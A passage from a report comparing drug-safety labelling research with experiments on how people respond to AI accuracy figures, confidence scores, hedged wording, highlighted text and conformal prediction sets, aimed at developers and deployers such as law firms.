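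In 2009 the regulator extended the warning to all antipsychotics, in a bulletin with limited circulation. It advised doctors to weigh the risks carefully but did not ask them to review existing patients. Prescribing did not change at once, but over the next two years the share of dementia patients prescribed antipsychotics fell from 18.4% to 13.5%. This was also a drop of about a quarter, but the earlier one took only a few months. Other guidance appeared around the same time, so the bulletin may have caused only part of the two-year decline.

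The comparison can't show whether specific instructions work faster than general advice, because the 2004 warning was also more urgent, reached more doctors and contained newer information. The best evidence that the instructions had an effect is that doctors changed different decisions after each warning. After the 2004 letter, more doctors took patients off the drugs and fewer started new patients on them. After the 2009 bulletin, which urged caution before treating patients but didn't call for a review, doctors started fewer patients on the drugs but didn't take more patients off them.

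Guthrie and colleagues also describe a systematic review of the effects of FDA warnings. Advice to monitor patients more closely had little effect, but advice to avoid a drug in a particular group of patients often reduced its use, especially when the FDA stated what prescribers should do. This makes sense, because a doctor who reads a general warning still has to work out which patients it affects and what to change. Closer monitoring also means extra work on every patient indefinitely, much like having lawyers check all of a model's output.

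Suppose a developer discovers that its model misreads the year in 8% of handwritten dates. It would do better to give customers that rate than to announce that "performance may vary on handwritten text". The notice should also ask customers to have a person check every handwritten date, and tell them to recheck the dates in batches they have already processed. Without the last instruction, a firm might apply the notice only to new work.

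A clear notice may do less than a change in procedure. The Spanish region of Valencia tried to reduce prescriptions of fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid, for pain not caused by cancer. In *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl*, a national safety warning appeared to have no lasting effect. A regional review programme that made these prescriptions harder to issue reduced them steadily, but they began to rise again soon after it ended. For a deployer, the equivalent would be software that holds back any document with a handwritten date until someone has checked it.

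### Effects beyond the target

Doctors who stop prescribing one drug often prescribe another instead. After the 2004 letter, prescriptions of risperidone and olanzapine fell quickly, and haloperidol, an older antipsychotic, partly replaced them. The regulator had said that it lacked the evidence to include other antipsychotics in its advice but could not rule out a risk. Five years later it concluded that the danger applied to all of them, which means that some patients had switched from a drug with a known risk to one whose risk nobody had yet established.

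Something similar could happen when one developer publishes a candid list of its model's errors and its competitors don't. A firm that switches because of the list may get a model that makes the same mistakes, or worse ones. Before switching, it should test the competitor's model on the kinds of document where the first model failed.

Warnings can also affect people who have less reason to worry. Montelukast use declined in every age group and at every level of asthma severity that Shanmugam and colleagues examined, although the evidence that the drug causes psychiatric harm is mixed. They conclude that the FDA may have difficulty aiming a warning at particular patients. Similarly, if a developer reports that its model has trouble with handwritten dates, customers may lose confidence in how it handles typed contracts. Publishing the error rate for typed documents in the same notice might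 help, though no prescribing study tests this.

Organisations sometimes add to the effect of a warning. After the FDA began warning about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, the US health system for military veterans introduced its own safety measures, and its prescriptions of the drug then fell. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* could not separate the effects of the warnings from those of the safety measures, but it raises the concern that the decline may have harmed public health, because smoking is so dangerous. It also found a 38% drop in prescriptions under Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. A deployer can likewise do harm by banning a model after an alarming report and going back to a process with more errors.

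### Doctors, patients and the committees that choose drugs

Wang and colleagues describe what doctors, patients and payers need from drug information. Doctors need to see benefits and harms side by side, and to know which patients to treat, what to monitor and what remains unknown, all in a form they can use during a short appointment. Patients want to know whether a treatment will noticeably improve their lives and how likely side effects are. Insurers and other payers must decide whether to cover a drug, for which patients and at what price, so they need to know how it compares with existing treatments across everyone they insure.

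In the US, payers leave these assessments to pharmacy and therapeutics committees, which draw up the formulary, the list of drugs a plan covers. Their task closely resembles a deployer's standing decision. A law firm that deploys AI, for example, also chooses among competing products, limits them to certain uses and sets conditions for people who will then make individual decisions.

Official drug information serves these committees poorly. The FDA has no channel designed for payers. It assesses whether a drug is effective and safe enough to sell, but payers need to know if the drug is better than what they already cover. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, but some insurers refused to pay for it because they saw no convincing evidence of a meaningful benefit. Similarly, a good test result does not show that a model would improve on a firm's current process.

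The format trials recruited patients and consumers, and the prescribing records mostly reflect the choices of individual doctors. None of this research tested how formulary committees, the readers who most resemble deployers, respond to different presentations of the same figures. Committees have more time and expertise than a patient reading a leaflet, so layout probably matters less to them and comparative data matter more.

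### Where the analogy breaks down

The FDA's reviewers examine a company's trial data before approving its label, whereas an AI developer usually writes its own model card and decides what to include. But independent review doesn't guarantee full disclosure. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had considered important. Much of the missing information was in public review documents, which can run to hundreds of pages. An outside evaluator could check an AI developer's figures, but someone would still need to make sure that the main uncertainties appeared in the document deployers read.

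Drugs also change less than models do. A tablet approved ten years ago normally contains the same active ingredient today, so doctors can gain experience with it and regulators can add newly discovered risks to the label. A developer may replace a model within months, and the old error rates may not apply to the new version. Each figure therefore needs a version number and a test date, and deployers need to know which figures the developer has remeasured since the last update.

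Before approval, drug companies normally have to show that patients do better with the drug than similar patients without it, although this standard has slipped. According to Wang and colleagues, the share of new drugs approved solely on trials without a comparison group rose from about 4% in the mid-1990s to 17% in 2015–2017. Many approvals also depend on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for what patients care about. Of the new cancer drugs approved from 2006 to 2023, fewer than a third had evidence that they helped patients live longer.

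Most AI test scores resemble surrogate endpoints. A model's score on law exam questions stands in for the quality of its work on a firm's own cases, but a higher score may not mean better work. In another trial, with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin added a short explanation of what surrogate results leave unproven. With the explanation, 71% of people chose a drug shown to prevent heart attacks over one shown only to lower cholesterol, compared with 59% without it. A developer could add a similar sentence to a test score, saying that the developer has not measured how often the model makes mistakes in real legal work.

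Drug labels also have no real equivalent of per-case confidence. They may give separate rates for older patients or people with kidney disease, but they don't state the chance that a drug will work for a particular patient. Evidence on drug labels can therefore help developers present overall error rates, rates for different types of case, and notices about newly found faults, but it offers little guidance on displaying a confidence score beside each answer.

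Deployers have one advantage over doctors because they can test the alternatives on the same cases. A patient can't both take a drug and not take it over the same period, so drug companies have to compare different groups of people. A law firm, for example, can give the same 500 documents to its lawyers and to the model, have an expert settle the disagreements and check a sample of the labels they agree on, and find out within weeks how the two compare.

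## Experiments that show people an AI's accuracy and confidence as numbers

Researchers have tested how people respond to figures for an AI system's accuracy and confidence. In a typical experiment, participants make a decision, see the AI's advice and then choose whether to change their answer. Some also see the AI's overall accuracy (100% minus its error rate), some see its confidence in that particular piece of advice, and some see both.

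### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments with online crowd workers. In the largest, 1,994 people read about 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person had wanted to see the other again. Some participants learned nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model, regardless of what they were told about its accuracy.

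Yin and colleagues measured how often people's final answers matched the model's (agreement) and how often people who at first disagreed with the model changed their answer to match it (switching). During the first 20 dates, people followed the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was 60%, 70% or not given. The effect was modest, with stated accuracy explaining about 4% of the variation between people in agreement and 6% in switching.

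Participants then learned their own score on those 20 dates and the model's, which was always 80%. For the remaining dates, stated accuracy explained only 0.7% of the variation in agreement and 1.4% of the variation in switching. Agreement rose in every group, even among people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and had just seen it score lower. Participants had probably compared the model with themselves, since only 68 of the 1,994 had done as well as it did.

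The other two experiments varied the model's score on the first 20 dates. In the second, with 757 people, those who saw a score of 55% then followed the model about equally whether its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. Stated accuracy still made a difference to those who saw a perfect score. In the third, with 1,042 people, the observed score affected how much people followed the model whatever its stated accuracy. Stated accuracy also mattered, even after a score of 55%, perhaps because the two stated figures were further apart (50% and 90%). Seeing how a model performs therefore weakens the influence of its published accuracy but doesn't always remove it.

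A developer's accuracy figure probably matters most before a customer has its own results, which is also when the customer decides whether to buy. Afterwards, customers may give too much weight to a few early results. If a model is right 90% of the time, it will score 80% or lower on about one in eight samples of 20 cases. On 200 similar cases, it would almost never score that low. Developers could tell customers how many cases to test before concluding that the published figure is wrong for them.

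People may also trust a model more simply because it comes with an accuracy figure. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, varied the stated accuracy of a model that helped people detect deception. Trust fell only slightly as the figure dropped from 87% to 50%, and even 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, produced more trust than no figure at all. Readers need something to compare the figure with, and any developer can supply the accuracy of guessing.

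People can also rely too little on a good model even when they are told its accuracy. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people tried to identify computer-generated faces with an AI's help. They did better when they were told the AI's accuracy than when they had to judge it by watching. But when they were truthfully told that the AI was 90% accurate, they were right only 65% of the time. Some participants were given false figures, and they agreed more with the 90% accurate AI labelled "60%" than with the AI that really was 60% accurate.

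In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues told 27 people that an AI had been about 76% accurate on picture puzzles. Seeing the AI's answers raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, still far below 76%. Everyone saw the 76% figure, so the study can't show how people would have done without it.

Stated accuracy doesn't always have a measurable effect. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju tested it with loan applications in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (2023) and found no significant effect on agreement or switching, according to Cau and Spano's *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025). Cau and Spano also describe an experiment in which people estimated jail terms for 20 legal cases and trusted a more accurate AI more. These results are compatible,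 because an effect as modest as the one in the speed-dating experiments could easily be weaker in another task. But a developer can't rely on an accuracy figure alone to produce the right amount of reliance.

### Confidence scores and complementary knowledge

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores with 72 people who predicted other people's incomes with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI's advice more often when its confidence was high than when it was low, but seeing the scores did not make their final decisions more accurate.

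A sample of 72 people could miss a modest improvement, but Zhang and colleagues offered another explanation. People struggled with the same cases as the AI, so when they rejected its doubtful advice, their own answers were just as doubtful.

The law firm could have the same problem. A lawyer using the accurate signal from the earlier example accepts the 8,000 safer labels, which contain 200 errors, and decides the 2,000 doubtful ones herself. If she gets 40% of those wrong, as the AI does, the firm has paid for 2,000 readings and still has 1,000 errors. If she gets only 10% wrong, the total falls to 400.

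The lawyer can help even if she is less accurate than the model overall. Suppose she would mislabel 15% of the easier documents. Her overall error rate would be 14%, compared with the model's 10%, but together they would get only 4% wrong, because she is good at the documents the model is more likely to mislabel. Researchers call this complementary knowledge. For example, she might know a client's nickname for a project, or remember a phone call that explains an ambiguous email.

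Developers can help by describing what the low-confidence cases have in common. A lawyer may do no better than the model if its confidence is low because a scan is illegible, but much better if it is low because the names are unfamiliar to the model. The firm can measure how well lawyers do by having them label a sample of low-confidence documents without seeing the model's answers. It should use their accuracy on those documents, which may be well below their average, to decide whether checking is worth the cost.

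### Both figures at once

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the speed-dating task again, with 1,224 people. Each participant saw a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% and a confidence score for every prediction. Half the participants saw only scores between 50% and 80%, and the others saw only scores between 80% and 100%. After 20 dates, participants learned that the model had been right about either 55% or 95% of them.

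The table shows how the two figures affected participants whose model was right 55% of the time, before they learned the model's score. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

| Outcome | High instead of low confidence | 90% instead of 60% stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions were right | 0.72 (0.55 to 0.89) | 0.26 (0.09 to 0.42) |
| Agreement | 0.12 (−0.04 to 0.28) | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.34) |
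| Switching | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.31) | 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34) |
| Self-reported trust | no effect found | 0.37 (0.20 to 0.53) |

Confidence strongly affected people's beliefs about the predictions but had little effect on their behavior. Rechkemmer and Yin conclude that accuracy generally influences people's willingness to follow a model more than confidence does. But before the feedback, accuracy and confidence had nearly equal effects on agreement and switching, with intervals that overlap almost entirely. The results after the feedback support the conclusion better, because the observed score then had a larger effect than confidence on every measure except belief.

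Each participant also saw scores from only one part of the scale, so the experiment tested whether people follow a generally confident model more than a generally unsure one. It did not test how well people use large differences in confidence to choose between outputs, which is what a deployer would want the scores for.

Cau and Spano's experiment is more useful on that point, because everyone who received AI advice saw both high and low confidence scores. Their 288 participants, some of whom worked without AI, decided on loan applications. Cau and Spano expected confidence to act as a "tiebreaker" when stated accuracy is fairly high, tipping people towards or away from the advice. Averaged over the eight main applications, people followed 84% of high-confidence advice and 61% of low-confidence advice. The stated accuracy was 83% throughout, so the experiment can't show whether confidence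 would matter less if the stated accuracy were lower.

The high-confidence advice was right on only two of four applications, and the low-confidence advice on three of four. Cau and Spano had deliberately included many wrong predictions to study over-reliance. People who saw the advice made the right decision about 52% of the time, whereas copying the AI every time would have given them 62.5%. Because people pay attention to confidence signals, a signal that is higher when the AI is less accurate can do harm. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) found in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* that warnings in words also help only when they appear on the outputs that are wrong.

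Another problem was that Cau and Spano had made the scores by converting a measure of the model's uncertainty to a scale from 0 to 100, so the percentages were not probabilities of being right. The low scores ranged from 9% to 43%. Read as probabilities, they would mean that the opposite decision was more likely to be right than the model's accept-or-reject recommendation. Developers should express confidence as a percentage only when they mean the probability that the output is correct.

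Participants' own accounts would not have revealed how much the scores influenced them. Those who also saw an explanation of the advice ranked the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy as the least important information on the screen, behind the loan details and the explanation. A developer testing a display should watch how customers use it as well as ask what they find useful.

### Following more and choosing better

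Showing people a model's overall accuracy mostly changes how much they follow it in general, and showing its confidence in each case changes which outputs they accept, but neither guarantees better decisions.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows why with an example. An AI is right in two-thirds of cases, and people follow two-thirds of its advice. If they reject exactly the advice that is wrong, every final decision is right. If they accept all the wrong advice and reject half of the right advice, only a third of their decisions are right. The level of reliance is the same in both cases and matches the AI's accuracy.

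Conversely, decisions can improve without people getting any better at spotting errors. Schoeffer and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, note that people who can't tell right advice from wrong may still do better by following more of it. Almost everyone in the first speed-dating experiment would have scored higher by copying the model. A figure that persuades people to do this is useful, but a deployer that wants people to follow nearly all of a model's advice could save money by skipping most of the review.

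Experiments should measure how often people accept right advice separately from how often they correct wrong advice. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, 80 people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with advice from an AI that was right on six of them. People who saw only the AI's answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. People who also saw the AI's probability for each possible answer accepted 55.0% and corrected 35.0%. Final accuracy was almost the same, at 47.0% with the probabilities and 48.5% without, because people who saw them corrected more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

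Each group had only 20 people, so these differences may be due to chance. In the same study, a written explanation from the AI raised accuracy to 72.5%, so people could improve on this task with the right help. On picture puzzles, with another 100 people, the group that saw probabilities had the highest accuracy (60.5%), but its lead over the other groups with AI support was not statistically significant.

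### Quiz players who knew what the AI didn't

People with complementary knowledge can do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one type of question, a team first gave its own answer. It then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and settled on a final answer.

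The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen agent's answer was right 59.4% of the time, and the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two agents to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time, less often than the final answers were. The question writers designed the questions so that people and AI would struggle with different things, so the benefit is likely to be smaller in most workplaces.

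Confidence scores had little to do with this success. An observer who studied recordings of the matches attributed only 2.2% of the teams' revisions to the scores, and those revisions were right about half the time. On one question, an agent gave a wrong answer with 93% confidence while the other gave the right answer with 87%. Different people had built the agents, and their scores were not necessarily comparable. A deployer that uses models from two developers has the same problem, and should check both sets of scores against its own cases before comparing them.

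The players learned from experience instead. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later on. No team played without confidence scores, so we can't tell from the study whether removing them would have made a difference. Gor and colleagues recommend showing users where an AI has succeeded and failed, by subject. A law firm's review software could display the model's record separately for contracts, emails and handwritten notes.

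### Would organisations respond in the same way?

Most participants in these experiments had little at stake. In the first speed-dating experiment, Yin and colleagues paid some people a flat $1.50 and others up to $4 more for correct answers. The bonus made no detectable difference to how much people followed the model, but it was a much smaller stake than a court penalty. *Missing Pieces* (2024) studied gig drivers who used a tool in their real work to estimate their earnings. Different ways of showing the tool's uncertainty did not all affect trust and reliance in the same way. Drivers' views of how accurate the estimates had been helped to predict how much they meant to rely on the tool, much as observed accuracy mattered in the online experiments.

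The online participants were also bad at the tasks. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, people's own predictions for the first 20 dates were right 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so they had little to add when the model was wrong. Lawyers reviewing documents should have more to contribute, although the contract lawyers in the Redgrave review lowered the AI tool's recall. Rechkemmer and Yin also cite *Misplaced Trust* (2020) as evidence that how well people adjust their trust to a model's confidence may depend on their skill in maths and logic.

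Most of the models were simple classifiers that current systems would easily outperform on many tasks, which limits what the experiments can show about how accurate a person and a model are together. Suppose a lawyer is right 85% of the time on yes-or-no labels and her errors are independent of the model's. She would be right in 79% of her disagreements with a model that is right 60% of the time, but in only 15% of her disagreements with one that is right 97% of the time. If she overruled the more accurate model every time they disagreed, she would introduce more errors than she corrected.

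Good confidence scores for each label could help her more in that situation, because even a model with 97% overall accuracy may be right only 60% of the time on a small group of labels. If the scores identify that group, she can overrule the model on those labels and leave the rest alone. The experiments suggest that people will notice such scores, but don't show how well people would use them when errors are this rare.

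Participants also received little feedback. In the speed-dating experiments, they saw one summary of the scores halfway through and never learned which predictions had been wrong. The quiz players improved within sessions of about two hours, and a firm has months to learn. But it gets no feedback on the labels it accepts unless somebody checks a sample of them.

The largest difference may be that participants decided for themselves how to use each score, whereas an organisation can set a rule. Cohen and colleagues used answers people had already given to the picture puzzles to calculate how well one such rule would have worked. The rule was to accept the AI's answer when the AI's most likely option was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise to keep the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same people used the probabilities as they liked.

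The rule did better than the people because it accepted 95.0% of the AI's right answers, while the people had accepted only 75.8%. It corrected 31.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for the people.

Nobody in the study worked under the rule, and real reviewers might ignore it or pay less attention because of it. A firm could test this by having half its reviewers follow a fixed threshold while the others use the scores as they see fit, then asking an expert to check a sample of labels from both groups.

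## Experiments with worded uncertainty, highlighted text and sets of answers

A percentage works well beside a short answer, but a single percentage for a two-page summary doesn't show which sentence to doubt. A developer can instead have the model hedge in words, mark the doubtful parts of its text, or list several possible answers. Researchers have tested all three methods on people.

### "I'm not sure, but"

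In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". All participants could use the internet.

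| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges clearly improved accuracy, while the smaller gain from general hedges could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the hedge's perspective matters. But they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy when they compared the two hedged groups directly, so the evidence for preferring "I'm not sure" to "it's not clear" is weak. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system than people in the other two AI groups, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid the wording that improved accuracy most.

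The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. The hedges probably helped by leading people to check other sources. Participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of answers without one. Searching worked well on these questions, since the people without AI searched for nearly all of them and scored highest.

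Random hedges would be much less useful on a better model. A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the answer was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the answer was right, so a hedge raises accuracy overall only if the answer is at least 26% likely to be wrong. The threshold for general hedges is about 44%. Both thresholds are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis of small groups, but a developer whose model is right 95% of the time shouldn't have it hedge every answer.

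Small changes in wording may also have large effects. Readers in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) relied on answers introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68%, "I'm pretty certain it's" 80%, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4%. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 readers per phrase, so the exact gaps between phrases are unreliable. Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with 73% of the answers that carried a first-person hedge. The two studies used different tasks, but the fluent paragraph and list of links that followed each hedge in Kim and colleagues' study may have undone much of its effect.

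### Hedges in the right and wrong places

A hedge can also lower acceptance of right and wrong outputs alike. In a study by Poelitz and colleagues, 210 people in the UK watched recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces according to someone's spoken-style instructions. Only about 36% of the placements were right, and most participants could not see the board, so they had to judge each move from the AI's message.

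| Message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With a description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| With a description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

The researchers could put hedges on wrong moves only because they knew the answers. When they placed hedges using the model's own uncertainty instead, acceptance fell by 18 points for right moves and 7 points for wrong moves, compared with the description alone. Neither drop was statistically significant, but poor results are likely because these hedges were barely better targeted than random ones. Of the hedged moves, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves.

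Kim and colleagues' hedges improved accuracy even though they were random, probably because participants could look up the answer. Participants in the puzzle experiment had nothing else to consult. A hedge that carries little information may therefore still help a lawyer who has the source document open, though she will also spend time checking outputs that were right.

The precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right moves unchanged, even though it included no estimate of uncertainty. In document review, a developer could have the model quote the passage it based each label on, so that a lawyer can quickly see when the passage doesn't fit the label.

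### What readers infer from an explanation

When a model answers without hedging, readers have to guess from the text how reliable the answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares these guesses with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, without seeing those probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

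The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counting how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, but readers' confidence scored only 59% to 60%. Readers of the multiple-choice answers also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The developers of these models therefore had useful information about errors that readers couldn't get from the text.

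In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at spotting wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and the phrase. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may contribute. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

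The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the phrase fit the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated than with the default explanations and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

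Matched wording can thus improve a reader's judgement of the model without improving the final decision, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found with confidence scores. The researchers had also chosen questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time, so readers had more errors to find than usual.

### Marking words and reasoning steps

A long answer can contain both solid and doubtful claims, so it seems sensible to show readers which claims are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people, nearly all graduates and none in medical jobs. Participants answered eight hard medical questions with the help of responses from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could also follow the links in a response or search the web.

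One group of 48 saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole response. A third saw a diagram that split the response into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw individual words shaded red, and the lower the probability the model had assigned to a word, the darker its shade.

The displays changed how people reached their answers but did not make those answers significantly more accurate. Accuracy was 65.7% without uncertainty information, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with the single score.

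People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no cues. Agreement rose by about six points on both right and wrong responses. Perhaps the unshaded words reassured people. Low probability is also a poor guide to factual error. A model that could equally well write "contract" or "agreement" assigns a modest probability to each, though both are correct. It may also assign a high probability to every word of a common misconception. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding where to look, but others called it "visual noise".

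People checked outside sources less when they were shown the diagram. They clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without cues, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that readers may treat a detailed display as a substitute for checking. This is a serious risk for a deployer that relies on staff to check a model's work, because the display comes from the same model that made the error.

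Part of the reduction may have been sensible, though. People with the diagram searched on about 34% of the wrong responses and 16% of the right ones, so most of the searches they skipped would have confirmed a right answer. They probably also clicked fewer links when the response was wrong. Since accuracy hardly changed, the experiment doesn't show whether the diagram saved people effort or made them careless.

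The diagram and the single score also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, by 0.29 and 0.16 points on a five-point scale. That could be healthy, since people in every group trusted their own answers more than the AI's. The displays are harder to compare than they look because each used a different method of estimating uncertainty as well as a different layout. The word scores came from the model's probabilities, and the other scores came from asking the model how sure it was. The researchers also did not recalibrate all of the scores, and better-calibrated scores might have produced different results.

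### How conformal prediction builds a set of answers

A model that chooses from a fixed list can indicate uncertainty by giving a set of answers instead of one. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer at a rate the deployer chooses. Suppose the law firm wants to sort documents into ten types, such as contracts, letters and invoices, and wants the right type to be in the set 95% of the time.

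The firm sets aside 500 documents that the model has never seen and has an expert label them. For each one it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct type. A high score means that the model thought the correct type unlikely. The firm sorts the 500 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 476th as its cut-off. In general, for *n* labelled cases and an accepted miss rate *α*, the cut-off is the score at position

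(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

which here is 501 × 0.95 ≈ 476. Suppose the cut-off turns out to be 0.88. For each new document, the firm then lists every type whose score is no higher than 0.88, which means every type with a probability of at least 12%. If the model gives 93% to "contract", the set contains only "contract". If it gives 45% to "letter", 30% to "memo", 14% to "contract" and little to anything else, the set contains all three.

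The method works because a new document drawn in the same way as the 500 is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. The chance that its score is among the lowest 476 of the 501 is therefore 476/501, or just over 95%. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) explains that this argument requires only that the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that their order carries no information. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. A poor model's sets still contain the correct answer about 95% of the time, but they are larger.

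### What the guarantee leaves out

The 95% is an average over documents, and people easily mistake it for a statement about each one. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that an example set containing diseases B and D means "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability", but the method doesn't guarantee that for a particular patient. If nine documents in ten are easy and their sets contain the right type 99% of the time, the sets for the hard ones could be right only 60% of the time and the average would still be about 95%. A lawyer looking at a hard document, such as a faded handwritten note, would then have far less assurance than the label suggests.

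Developers can check for this by publishing coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, for each type of case and each size of set. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports coverage by set size for 25,000 images, and it stayed between about 95% and 98% at every size. Large gaps in coverage are therefore not inevitable, but a deployer can't rule them out from the overall figure.

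The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the firm might have drawn to set its cut-off. It holds for 20 labelled documents as well as for 500, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use samples that are too small. If many firms each used 20 documents, about one in twenty would have coverage below 86%. With 500 documents each, about one in twenty would have coverage below roughly 93%.

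Distribution shift removes the guarantee. If the developer chose the cut-off using clean scans and the firm has faded photocopies, the firm's documents are not exchangeable with the developer's. The firm can fix this by labelling a sample of its own documents and choosing a new cut-off, but it needs the model's probability for each type, which not every developer supplies. Poelitz and colleagues could not get word probabilities for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 and had to ask those models to state their confidence instead.

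### Trials of answer sets with people

Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with 450 people and three tasks: naming objects in briefly shown photographs, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Some people had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers every time, and others saw conformal sets, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. The researchers matched the two kinds of sets so that both contained the right answer about equally often.

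On every task, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed sets of three answers. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given fixed sets. The gains were largest when the conformal set contained a single answer. People also chose an answer from the set about as often as its stated coverage warranted.

The comparison favoured conformal sets, because the people who saw three answers weren't told their order or the model's confidence in them. No group saw the model's top answer with a confidence score, which a deployer would probably use if it didn't use conformal sets. On two of the three tasks, the people with conformal sets would also have been right more often if they had copied the model's top answer. On the emotion task, the model alone was right 67.2% of the time.

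Zhang and colleagues also tested confidence scores, and their results were less favourable to conformal sets. Their 600 participants labelled images from a collection with 1,000 categories. Some had no help, and the rest saw either the model's top answer with its score, the model's top ten answers with scores, or a conformal set. On ordinary images, people shown conformal sets did no better than people shown scored answers, and sometimes did worse. On images the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow and frost, conformal sets had some advantage, especially when they were small.

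This pattern makes sense because the model's scores were well calibrated on ordinary images, so people could rely on them, but were less trustworthy on distorted ones. The conformal sets grew with distortion and still contained the right answer fairly often, although the guarantee no longer applied. But sets can become too large to be useful. Even among the undistorted test images, nearly 5% had sets of more than 60 labels, and few people will read through that many.

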